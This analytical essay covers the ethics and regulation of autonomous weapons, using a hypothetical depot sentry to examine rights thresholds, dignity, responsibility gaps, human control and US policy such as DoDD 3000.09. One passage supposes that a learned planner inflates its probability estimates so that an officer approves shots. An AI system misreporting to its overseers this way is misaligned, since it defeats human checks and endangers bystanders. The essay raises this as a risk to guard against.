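The German judges treated uncertainty as a further reason against killing the passengers, whereas under the efficiency threshold it only reduces the expected benefit. The philosopher Seth Lazar has explored how people who believe in rights should deal with risk, both when a victim has created it and when a killer takes it.

Trumbull quotes Lazar describing the view that people should lose their right to life only through "something beyond mere bad luck". This view is a problem for McMahan's example of the careful driver, because thousands of other drivers took the same small risk that day and only luck makes this one liable to be killed. McMahan concedes that the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight, but he thinks it is enough to decide the case when one of them has to die.

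In later work on risky killing, Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong when the killer thought the person was more likely to be innocent. Gambling more recklessly with someone's life shows them less respect and leaves them less secure. A guard who shoots the farmer when 99% sure that he is a saboteur wrongs him, but a guard who shoots when only 30% sure wrongs him more, even though the farmer dies in both cases.

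The ordinary sum leaves this idea out, because *W* stays the same whatever the evidence. With *W* at 10 and a 70% chance that the stranger is innocent, the expected loss is 8 from shooting and 11 from warning, so the planner shoots. If *W* instead rises with the chance of innocence, *q*, so that *W* = 10 × (1 + *q*), it becomes 17 at 70%. The expected loss from shooting is then 12.9, and the planner gives a warning. If a second look with the cameras lowers the chance of innocence to about 21%, the expected loss from shooting falls to about 3.5, and shooting is again the best option. Weak evidence now counts against a shot twice, because it reduces the shot's benefit and makes a mistake count as worse.

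This improves the sum but does not turn it into a constraint. If the loss from a successful attack rises from 100 to about 132, the planner again shoots a stranger who is probably innocent. Ruling that out at any ordinary level of stakes also requires a ban on shooting anyone whose probability of innocence is above a fixed limit.

### When may rights give way?

Few defenders of rights would keep every limit if the alternative were the destruction of a city. Threshold deontology is the view that ordinary benefits cannot justify breaching a right, but high enough stakes can. Nagel comes close to this view, since he would keep absolute limits unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Nozick leaves open whether side constraints might yield to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". McMahan accepts that averting a disaster might justify killing someone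 who is not liable, although it would still wrong that person.

Threshold deontologists and supporters of the efficiency threshold therefore both allow some killing of innocent people, but they disagree about what kind of threshold applies and what may count toward it. Threshold deontologists allow such killing only to prevent a disaster, whereas any net gain is enough to meet the efficiency threshold.

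A designer could copy part of this by setting *W* very high, but the planner would still differ from a threshold deontologist. The planner adds up all benefits, so enough minor ones, such as saved fuel and shorter delays, could eventually outweigh any finite *W*. A threshold deontologist can ignore minor benefits and consider only deaths and comparable harms. At the depot, the lives of sleeping soldiers might then count toward the threshold, but not the price of the ammunition.

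An expected-value calculation treats a 1% chance of saving a million people the same as saving 10,000 for certain. Nagel seems instead to set two separate tests, one for the size of the stakes and one for certainty. The 1% chance would fail the second test however many lives were involved.

Nagel adds that passing both tests does not make the killing "all right". Someone who breaks an absolute limit to prevent a catastrophe may have had no acceptable choice but still cannot claim to be justified. He takes seriously the possibility that a person can face a situation where every option is wrong. A planner cannot represent this possibility because it always has a best option, even if all the options are terrible.

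### The consequentialist replies

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that numbers matter, because each of the ten soldiers the sentry fails to save also has only one life. Surveys about a runaway trolley partly support them. The vast majority of people would flip a switch to divert it from five people onto one, but the vast majority would not push a man with a large backpack onto the track to stop it, although the result is the same. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Trumbull quotes, thinks that the reluctance to push partly reflects an aversion to using personal force, and that pushing the man would be legitimate from a utilitarian perspective. If Greene is right, that reluctance is weak evidence for a moral rule. But Nozick's argument from separate lives does not depend on trolley cases. Nagel and McMahan accept that numbers can matter, so the remaining dispute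 is whether numbers alone are enough.

Another reply is that it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent several, because if killing is so bad, there should be less of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "paradox of deontology" depends on assuming both that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that the badness of several killings adds up. Nozick rejects both assumptions, so he does not contradict himself. In Nagel's terms, the duty is to avoid murder at all costs, not to prevent it at all costs.

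The prohibition is harder to defend when the victim would die anyway. Trumbull imagines two pilots who know that an attack on a munitions factory will kill ten children in the school next door, and that another plane will carry it out if they refuse. They could first drop a small bomb that kills one child and makes the other nine run to safety. Trumbull considers this better than killing all ten but doesn't claim that it is permissible. The consequentialist has the stronger case here, because refusing to drop the small bomb protects nobody. But in practice, pilots would rarely know that the child would die anyway or that the others would run to safety.

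Consequentialists also call thresholds arbitrary. If preventing 1,000 deaths can justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see why preventing 999 cannot. But their own method also requires someone to choose numbers, including *W*, so arbitrariness is not a decisive objection. The more serious problem is explaining why rights give way at all if one person's gain can never make up for another's loss. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Applied to rights, the criticism is that he shows at most that they carry some weight, but treats them as if nothing could outweigh them. Threshold deontologists avoid this mistake, but they have not agreed on where the threshold lies or why.

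A consequentialist may have good reasons to put a flat ban in the sentry's software. Nagel points out that an exception that seems justified in one conflict can set a precedent with disastrous long-term effects. He also warns that once leaders are allowed to weigh killings by their consequences, they can defend almost any killing by speculating about future freedom and peace. If commanders tend to exaggerate the value of what they are protecting, a sentry that never shoots a probable farmer could produce better results over many nights than one that recalculates each time. The two sides could then agree on how to program the depot sentry while disagreeing about why, and about what anyone should do in a real catastrophe.

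## Does it matter that a machine makes the judgment?

Suppose engineers have made the depot sentry as accurate as a good commander. It shoots the same people the commander would, gives the same warnings first and makes the same rare mistakes. Nobody near the fence is in more danger because a machine is on guard. Any remaining objection must then be about the machine's part in the decision, not about how many people die or whether they were liable to be killed.

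### Dignity

Heyns (2013), a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) noted in its summary of the report that he called this question an "overriding consideration". If letting machines decide is inherently wrong, technical competence cannot make it acceptable, even against enemy fighters.

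Heyns thinks machines should not have power over life and death because they lack "morality and mortality". He told the council when presenting the report that taking any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation" and that war without reflection is "mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. The philosopher Peter Asaro had reached a similar conclusion in 2012, based on the rights to life and due process. Killing is lawful only under limited conditions, so in Asaro's view a person must judge in each case whether those conditions hold, and armies have a duty not to delegate that judgment to machines. Human Rights Watch objects on grounds of dignity, arguing that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life because they are not alive.

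On this view, the sentry wrongs the saboteur by shooting him, even though a human guard could permissibly have shot him for the same reasons and with the same effect.

An obvious reply is that killing people with missiles and mines doesn't respect them either. Artillery often kills people whom nobody on the other side considered individually. Heyns could answer that a person at least deliberated about the bombardment, but the officers at the depot also deliberated before they switched on the sentry. Neither the officers nor the gunners thought about the particular person who died. The comparison with mines helps defenders of autonomous weapons less, because most states have banned mines designed to kill people, and many people are uneasy about those mines for much the same reason.

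The robotics researcher Amanda Sharkey, who is sympathetic to limits on these weapons, has doubts about relying on dignity alone. In a 2019 paper she points out that the word has several meanings and that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity. She recommends that opponents combine the dignity argument with other objections, such as the difficulty of complying with the law and the danger to international stability. This seems like good advice. Dignity may explain why people find the sentry disturbing, but the same objection also applies to many other impersonal ways of killing in war.

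The objection to machines making the judgment is stronger for police robots. Heyns later told the UN that protecting life and dignity outweighs any advantage of outsourcing police work to machines (UN News, *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*). He stressed that a state has a very different relationship with the people under its protection than with wartime enemies. Police also have no accepted practice of firing artillery at people they cannot see, so comparing police robots with existing weapons does much less to defend them.

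### Respect between persons

In 2016 the philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to say more exactly what is missing when a machine makes the judgment. He takes Nagel's principle about hostile treatment to mean that killing in war requires a relation between two people, in which the attacker recognizes the target as a person and finds something about them that makes the attack permissible. A guard who checks whether a stranger is a combatant acknowledges that the stranger might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes the check, then in a sense nobody decides whether the stranger lives or dies.

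Sparrow acknowledges the difficulty with this. If the sentry is only a tool, the relation could hold between the person at the fence and the officer who switched the sentry on. That officer doesn't know who will come, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away doesn't know who will be there either. When soldiers lay a mine, the victim's identity isn't even settled yet.

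Sparrow also finds a tension in the defenders' position. The more they praise a machine's ability to make complex choices by itself, the harder it becomes to believe that it merely carries out an officer's intention. But he accepts that some autonomous weapons will be simple enough to count as tools, so he bases his final argument on shared conventions about respect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet nearly everyone considers it a crime because of the contempt it expresses. The duty to respect the dead is the same across societies, even though they differ on what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt today, because most people see it that way.

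*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. It adds that if an army may send soldiers but expects to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, sending the machines is consistent with respect. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a feature of autonomous weapons that long-range weapons do not share. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human soldiers, who can understand what a life is worth. An army would then break this bargain by handing the attack to a machine, but not by using a missile aimed by a person. This would explain the intuition, but no soldier has explicitly agreed to such terms, and soldiers might just as well agree to face whichever weapons spare the most civilians. The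 farmer was also never part of the bargain.

People in danger may care more about surviving than about who makes the decision. Suppose human guards wrongly kill 10 of every 1,000 farmers who approach, and machines would kill 6. A farmer who knew these figures would probably choose the machines, and it would be strange to deny him that choice to protect his dignity. Sparrow discusses a real case, the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He replies that anyone who offers such a choice is in effect threatening people with soldiers unless they accept machines, so the civilians' preference is not real consent. His reply answers the claim that the civilians have agreed to the risk, but doesn't address whether drones make them safer.

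The appeal to survival works only if the machine is safer. If guards and machines would both kill 10 farmers in 1,000, a farmer who prefers that a person decide gives up no safety by insisting on it. So the appeal counts against Heyns's claim that dignity overrides everything else, but dignity could still be a decisive reason to have a person decide when the machine is no safer than a good commander.

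### The public conscience

Sparrow's argument depends on what most people think, and campaigners also have a legal reason to care about public opinion. The Martens clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention, covers situations that no treaty addresses. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, people in such situations are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted.

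For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries early in 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They also rated their agreement with several moral statements on a similar scale. The midpoint of both scales is 4.

| Average answer | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defense system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
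|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, people agreed with a principle that seems to forbid a system that kills by itself, and they rated that system lowest of the six uses. But its average rating was below the midpoint only in Britain. Many respondents apparently hold the principle in general but make an exception for a machine that defends their own side. The question described a defensive system and enemy units, so an offensive weapon used near civilians would probably get lower ratings.

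The averages may also overstate support, because people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to say they could not assess any of the six uses. The share of respondents who said this ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

Jungherr and colleagues also looked at what predicted people's ratings of the system that kills by itself. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons was associated with lower ratings, by about 0.17 points for a typical difference between respondents (one standard deviation). Belief in the benefits of AI in general was associated with higher ratings, by about 0.74 points. These are only correlations, but they suggest that opinion on such weapons could change as people's experience of ordinary AI changes.

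The results are a problem for Sparrow's comparison with corpses, which depends on a convention that nearly everyone shares and applies. If a survey asked people to rate the mutilation of enemy dead, the averages would presumably not be above the midpoint. The argument from the Martens clause holds up slightly better, since lawyers can treat the near-universal support for human control as evidence of public conscience. But that support is a better argument for requiring some form of control than for banning every weapon that selects its own targets.

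### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) try to explain the public's aversion with arguments that don't depend on it. They first argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, so no machine can reproduce it. That objection doesn't apply to the sentry imagined here, because its choices already match a good commander's. Their second argument is that even a machine that makes the right choices cannot make them for the right reasons.

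A soldier in a just war might kill only lawful targets, but do it because he hates their ethnic group. Something is still wrong with the way he kills. A sociopathic soldier is more like the sentry, because he has no hatred but isn't moved by moral considerations either. Armies can't always keep such people out, but Purves and colleagues distinguish that failure from a national policy of deploying large numbers of them. They think fielding autonomous weapons would resemble the policy.

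They treat this as a strong reason against the weapons, but one that could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. For example, they accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would improve on an ordinary mine in that respect, even though only the smarter mine would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, rejects the argument even as an objection in principle.

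One problem is that bad reasons may reflect badly on the person who acts without making the act wrong. The earlier example of the two bomber pilots, one of whom was secretly pleased about the children he would kill, also suggested this. If the saboteur is liable to be killed and no milder option would work, it is hard to see how the guard's motives could wrong him.

Another reply is that the right reasons can belong to the people who deploy the machine. Riesen argues in the Blog of the APA article that near-future robots cannot choose their own principles and goals, and that "they inherit their goals from us". If the officers programmed the sentry to shoot attackers because attackers threaten the soldiers asleep in the depot, that threat is the reason for the shot. Purves and colleagues could object that the officers' reasons concern a type of situation, not the person who came to the fence.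 But a general who orders a bombardment has reasons of the same kind. The reply is convincing for a sentry whose planner follows written conditions, but much less so for a learned system whose designers could not say why it fired.

The 2017 book chapter *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, argues that robots should be consequentialists even if consequentialism is false. According to its summary on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, this is because moral duties and prohibitions apply only to moral agents, and a robot without consciousness is probably not one. If so, the efficiency threshold would seem to be the correct program for the sentry, whatever Nozick and Nagel have shown about people.

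If the sentry is not an agent, its shots are the officers' acts, and the officers are still bound by the prohibition on killing the innocent for a net gain. Someone who may not shoot the farmer to save ammunition also may not build a device to do it. The chapter does not claim that creating a consequentialist robot is necessarily permissible.

### Mercy

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described aiming at an enemy soldier who jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The law of war would have allowed the shot, because the man was an enemy combatant who had not surrendered and was not disabled by wounds.

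Cases like this show that it is possible to obey every rule and still not choose what a good person would. Suppose that 100 enemy soldiers, all lawful targets, come within range over a month. A human guard spares five of them, while a machine that takes every lawful and useful shot spares none. An inspector who checked only for violations would find none by either.

A planner could represent some of this. Suppose an enemy soldier is certainly a combatant but is running away, and letting him go has an expected cost of 5 because he may fight again. As in the earlier sums, shooting him costs 1 + *A*, where *A* is the weight of an attacker's death. The planner shoots him if *A* is zero and spares him if *A* is 10, though at 10 it would still shoot an attacker who threatened a loss of 100. Giving enemy lives some weight therefore makes the machine hold fire whenever killing would achieve little.

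But the planner with *A* at 10 would shoot the same man if the penalty for letting him go were 12 instead of 5, perhaps because he was a skilled mechanic. Orwell held his fire because he had stopped seeing the man as a "Fascist", the category that had made him a target, and not because he had compared two such numbers. Designers could add a rule against shooting half-dressed men who run away, but they would have to think of each such case in advance, and enemy soldiers who learned of the rule could exploit it. They could also have the sentry spare one lawful target in twenty at random, but sparing soldiers by chance would not be an act of mercy.

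A rule also changes what it means to spare someone. A soldier who shows mercy could usually have withheld it, while a man who meets the conditions of a published rule can expect the army to follow it. This may be better for the man, because a soldier's mercy depends on his mood, the day's losses and whether he can see the target's face. The discretion that lets a soldier spare prisoners can also tempt him to abuse them. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* asks whether dehumanizing war would really be bad if machines removed some of its cruelty.

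How much mercy would be lost depends on how often soldiers hold fire when they could lawfully shoot, which armies have little reason to record. Until someone knows, a designer who wants the sentry to match a good commander should at least set *A* above zero. The sentry would then spare some of the people a soldier would spare, but not for the same reason, so anyone persuaded by Purves and colleagues will still think something is missing.

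### Who can answer for the killing?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes an earlier and more practical objection than the one about respect. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If no one can, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their families can never learn who killed them and why. The condition covers lawful deaths as well as crimes, so it would apply even to a sentry that never made a mistake.

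Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who could face it when there is no pilot.

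The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming them in those cases would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow objects that a shell does not choose its target. He argues that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less its commander controls the result, and that at some point punishing the commander becomes unfair.

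A machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and switching it off would not be enough. It would have to suffer in a way that moved others, so that people who punished the wrong machine would feel they had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would matter morally as much as a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to die instead of people. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes a weaker requirement, that a useful military robot should recognize human blame and respond to it. That might make the robot behave better, but a bereaved family would probably see it as repairing the robot rather than punishing it.

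Sparrow compares the resulting gap in responsibility to the one created by using child soldiers. Children make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility for killing. He expects intelligent weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, and concludes that using them would be unfair either to their victims or to the officers who take the blame.

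His argument concerns machines with far more independence than the depot sentry. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. An explicit planner may even make responsibility easier to trace. Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 20 to guarding a prisoner and 1 + *A* to killing one, and has no ban on shooting people who have surrendered. It will kill prisoners whenever *A* is below 19, but someone chose *A* and someone left out the ban. Responsibility is harder to trace when a system learns its behavior, since nobody chose the weights that its actions imply.

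In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman denies that there is a gap even then. The title refers to the share of blame that a human soldier would have borne, which Sparrow thinks would fall on nobody. Schieman treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and argues that familiar ideas of shared and command responsibility are enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing it does. *Warfare* gives a similar answer for today's systems, all of which someone decided to use, though it grants that blaming that person may seem unfair if the machine does something unpredictable.

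Whether it is fair to blame a commander depends largely on what the commander could foresee. Suppose tests show that an aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and a commander sends it into 5,000. The commander should expect about five such attacks and can fairly be blamed for them, even without controlling any one of them. A commander who sends out an untested weapon can be blamed for doing so. In both cases the commander is at fault for taking the risk, so Sparrow's worry about fairness mostly disappears.

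Part of his objection still holds, because taking an unjustified risk is usually a lesser wrong than deliberately bombing people who have surrendered. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, which the machine lacks, so the commander may be guilty of recklessness while nobody is guilty of the more serious crime that a human pilot would have committed. This is probably not intolerable, since the same thing happens when a badly maintained missile hits a hospital. But it gives armies a reason to test weapons thoroughly, because a commander can be held responsible for foreseeable results only if someone has found out what to expect.

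Requiring a person to approve each attack would not entirely remove the problem of responsibility. Sparrow points out that fighter pilots may have to rely on software that marks other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the software is wrong and the pilot fires, a human made the final decision, but someone still has to answer for the software's error.

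## What do rules on human control require before a machine may kill?

A person can control an armed machine by setting limits before switching it on, by approving each attack, or by stopping an attack that has begun. Governments that promise "human control" may mean any of these. Each method prevents different mistakes, and only limits set beforehand can change which action the machine's planning software ranks highest.

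### Three points of control

Officers at the depot might let the sentry fire only at vehicles, only within 50 meters of the fence, and only between midnight and 4 a.m. Outside those limits, shooting is not one of the planner's options, however large the benefit. The limits hold even if nobody is awake. But they don't prevent mistakes within them, so they would not protect a farmer who drove his tractor up to the fence at 2 a.m.

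Officers can also set the planner's weights beforehand, including *W*, which determines how heavily the planner counts killing a bystander against an option. These weights can change how the planner ranks its options, but they don't rule any out.

The duty officer approves or refuses a shot only after the planner has ranked the options. In the earlier sums, a stranger had a 0.3 chance of being an attacker and a warning cost 11. With *W* at 10, a shot cost 8, so the planner would propose shooting. Refusing the shot changes none of these numbers, so the planner will propose shooting the next such stranger too. If 40 such strangers came in a month, the planner would propose shooting all of them, and the officer would have to catch every proposal to shoot an innocent person, about 28 in total. Setting *W* to 20 raises the cost of a shot to 15, so the planner proposes a warning each time.

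Approval can add information. The officer may know that a neighbor lost a cow that afternoon, which a limit written last month could not take into account. This works only if the officer has a source of information besides the planner's output.

A planner that learns from experience might also learn to give the officer inflated estimates. Suppose the officer approves a shot only when the screen shows at least a 50% chance that the stranger is an attacker. A planner trained to minimize total cost could save 3 units per stranger by overstating that chance, because the officer would then approve the shot that costs 8 instead of ordering the warning that costs 11. Designers can reduce this risk by training the part that estimates probabilities only for accuracy.

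If a sentry gun needs an officer's approval, it holds fire when the officer doesn't respond, but if the officer has only a veto, it shoots. If the officer misses one prompt in ten, a gun that needs approval loses a tenth of its justified shots, while a gun subject only to a veto fires a tenth of the shots the officer would have refused. An enemy can also remove the veto by jamming the link to the guardroom. Even with a working link, a veto is useless if the gun gives five seconds' notice and the officer needs fifteen to study the picture, though it could work well for a missile that takes two minutes to arrive.

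All three kinds of control can fail together if they depend on the same bad data. During the US war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blames old information in the Pentagon's Maven targeting software and the officials behind it. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If one database supplies both the list of permitted targets and the details on the officer's screen, the officer can't find an error in the database by comparing the two.

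### What the US directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which supplied the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed the January 2023 update as the most recent.

Above all, the directive requires designers to give commanders and operators a way to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when these weapons use force, but it does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It also said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, a commander exercises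 judgment by deciding where and when to post the sentry and what limits to set on it, and nobody has to approve each shot.

A rule requiring approval of every strike would also have banned the weapons the directive regulates, because an autonomous weapon system by definition attacks without further human action. Some of those weapons defend bases and ships against what the directive calls "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles may arrive faster than anyone could approve shots to stop them.

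The directive is stricter about limits set beforehand. A weapon must finish its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop attacking or get new instructions from an operator. For example, a sentry weapon assigned to guard a fence until 4 a.m. may not keep shooting at 4:30 unless an operator has given it new instructions.

Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can intervene in an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that loses contact with its operators can therefore still comply, as long as it stays within its limits and senior officials have approved it.

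### Who has to approve the weapon

Unless an autonomous weapon system is exempt, senior officials must approve it before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

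The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and some supervised defensive weapons that fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people. They also cover autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Different versions of the depot system would fall into different categories:

| Version of the depot system | Category under the directive | Senior review? |
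|---|---|---|
| The gun shoots people while nobody watches | Autonomous | Yes |
| The gun shoots people unless the officer halts it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, because the targets are people |
| The gun shoots down a sudden swarm of drones unless the officer halts it | Autonomous, operator-supervised, defending a staffed base | No |
| The gun shoots only a person whom the officer has selected from the planner's ranked list | Semi-autonomous | No |
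| Software ranks strangers on a screen and has no link to a gun | Not a weapon system | No, the directive does not apply |

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator decides which targets to attack, even if the weapon finds, identifies and prioritizes those targets and chooses when to fire. The planner's ranking of targets then does not need senior review, although the ordinary rules on testing and legal review still apply. This exemption makes sense if the operator's choice is a real check. If operators nearly always accept the top suggestion, the weapon behaves much like an autonomous one but gets less scrutiny.

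One selection can also cover many attacks. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator who selects a formation of twelve tanks has authorized twelve attacks, and nobody has to check before each one whether the crew is surrendering.

Software like Israel's Lavender, which listed suspected militants for officers to approve, would probably fall outside the directive because it is not itself a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition. The case for changing the definition is strong, because the same planner can rank the same people in every version of the depot system.

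### What the reviewers check

Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps to its limits on time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need plans for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that the builders have shown that trained operators can understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures.

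Neither list requires reviewers to find out the weight *W* that the planner gives a civilian's life. The weapon must handle risks to non-targets in a way "consistent with commander and operator intent", so a planner with a low *W* can meet this test if its commander wants that. Legal reviewers would still have to consider whether the weapon can comply with the proportionality rule, but that rule sets no number to compare *W* with.

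The directive also builds a trade-off into its definition of safety. Developers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and the glossary defines minimizing as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is sensible to a point, but the directive gives no number for "acceptable" either, and the department that wants the weapon decides what level of risk is acceptable.

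An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the approval no longer covers it. An engineer could lower the sentry's *W* from 20 to 10 by editing one line, and the sentry would then fire in every case where it only gave a warning in the earlier example. That edit ought to count as a substantial change to the algorithm, but the directive does not mention weights, and a program office could treat it as a routine change of settings.

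The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defense committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI (reported in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. The directive requires weapons to follow the department's AI principles, so such lapses could also breach the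 directive.

### An order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), aims to speed up military use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS. Just Security was still calling for an update in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline.

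The order hints at what a new version might emphasize. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which for a planner would include setting its weights. It is controllable if people can monitor it and correct it as needed, which is close to being able to stop an attack. The order does not mention approval of individual attacks, but it makes commanders responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties and the law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that this leaves accountability inside the chain of command, without an external regulator.

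The Pentagon is organizing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a single headquarters for the military's drones, with initial operations due by October 1, 2027. The headquarters' stated mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making each attack cheaper for the United States than for its enemy. When attacks are cheaper, militaries usually launch more of them, which leaves a person who must approve each one less time to decide.

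### "Ultimate human responsibility"

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense act and sent the draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. If the framework became law, the Pentagon could not rewrite it, as it can its own directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

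The draft is more specific than the directive about what this involves. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would have to send them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the senior reviews into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

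These provisions would strengthen the power to stop an attack, which the directive guarantees only for some weapons. The records could matter even more, because investigators could use them to work out the value of *W* in a planner that has one, though a learned system's log may record what it chose but not why. But the draft would not require a person to approve each attack, and a commander can be fully responsible for a shot that nobody approved.

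The committee's text would prevent the Pentagon from dropping the senior reviews on its own authority, which is a modest but real gain. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer go further, describing a provision by Senator Mark Kelly as effectively overriding the president's order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because the text requires weapons to allow for supervision, and the Arms Control Association notes that the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Enforcement might also be weak, because the testing office that would check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

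Other senators proposed their own rules. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons and from deciding to launch them, but the committee left that out. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

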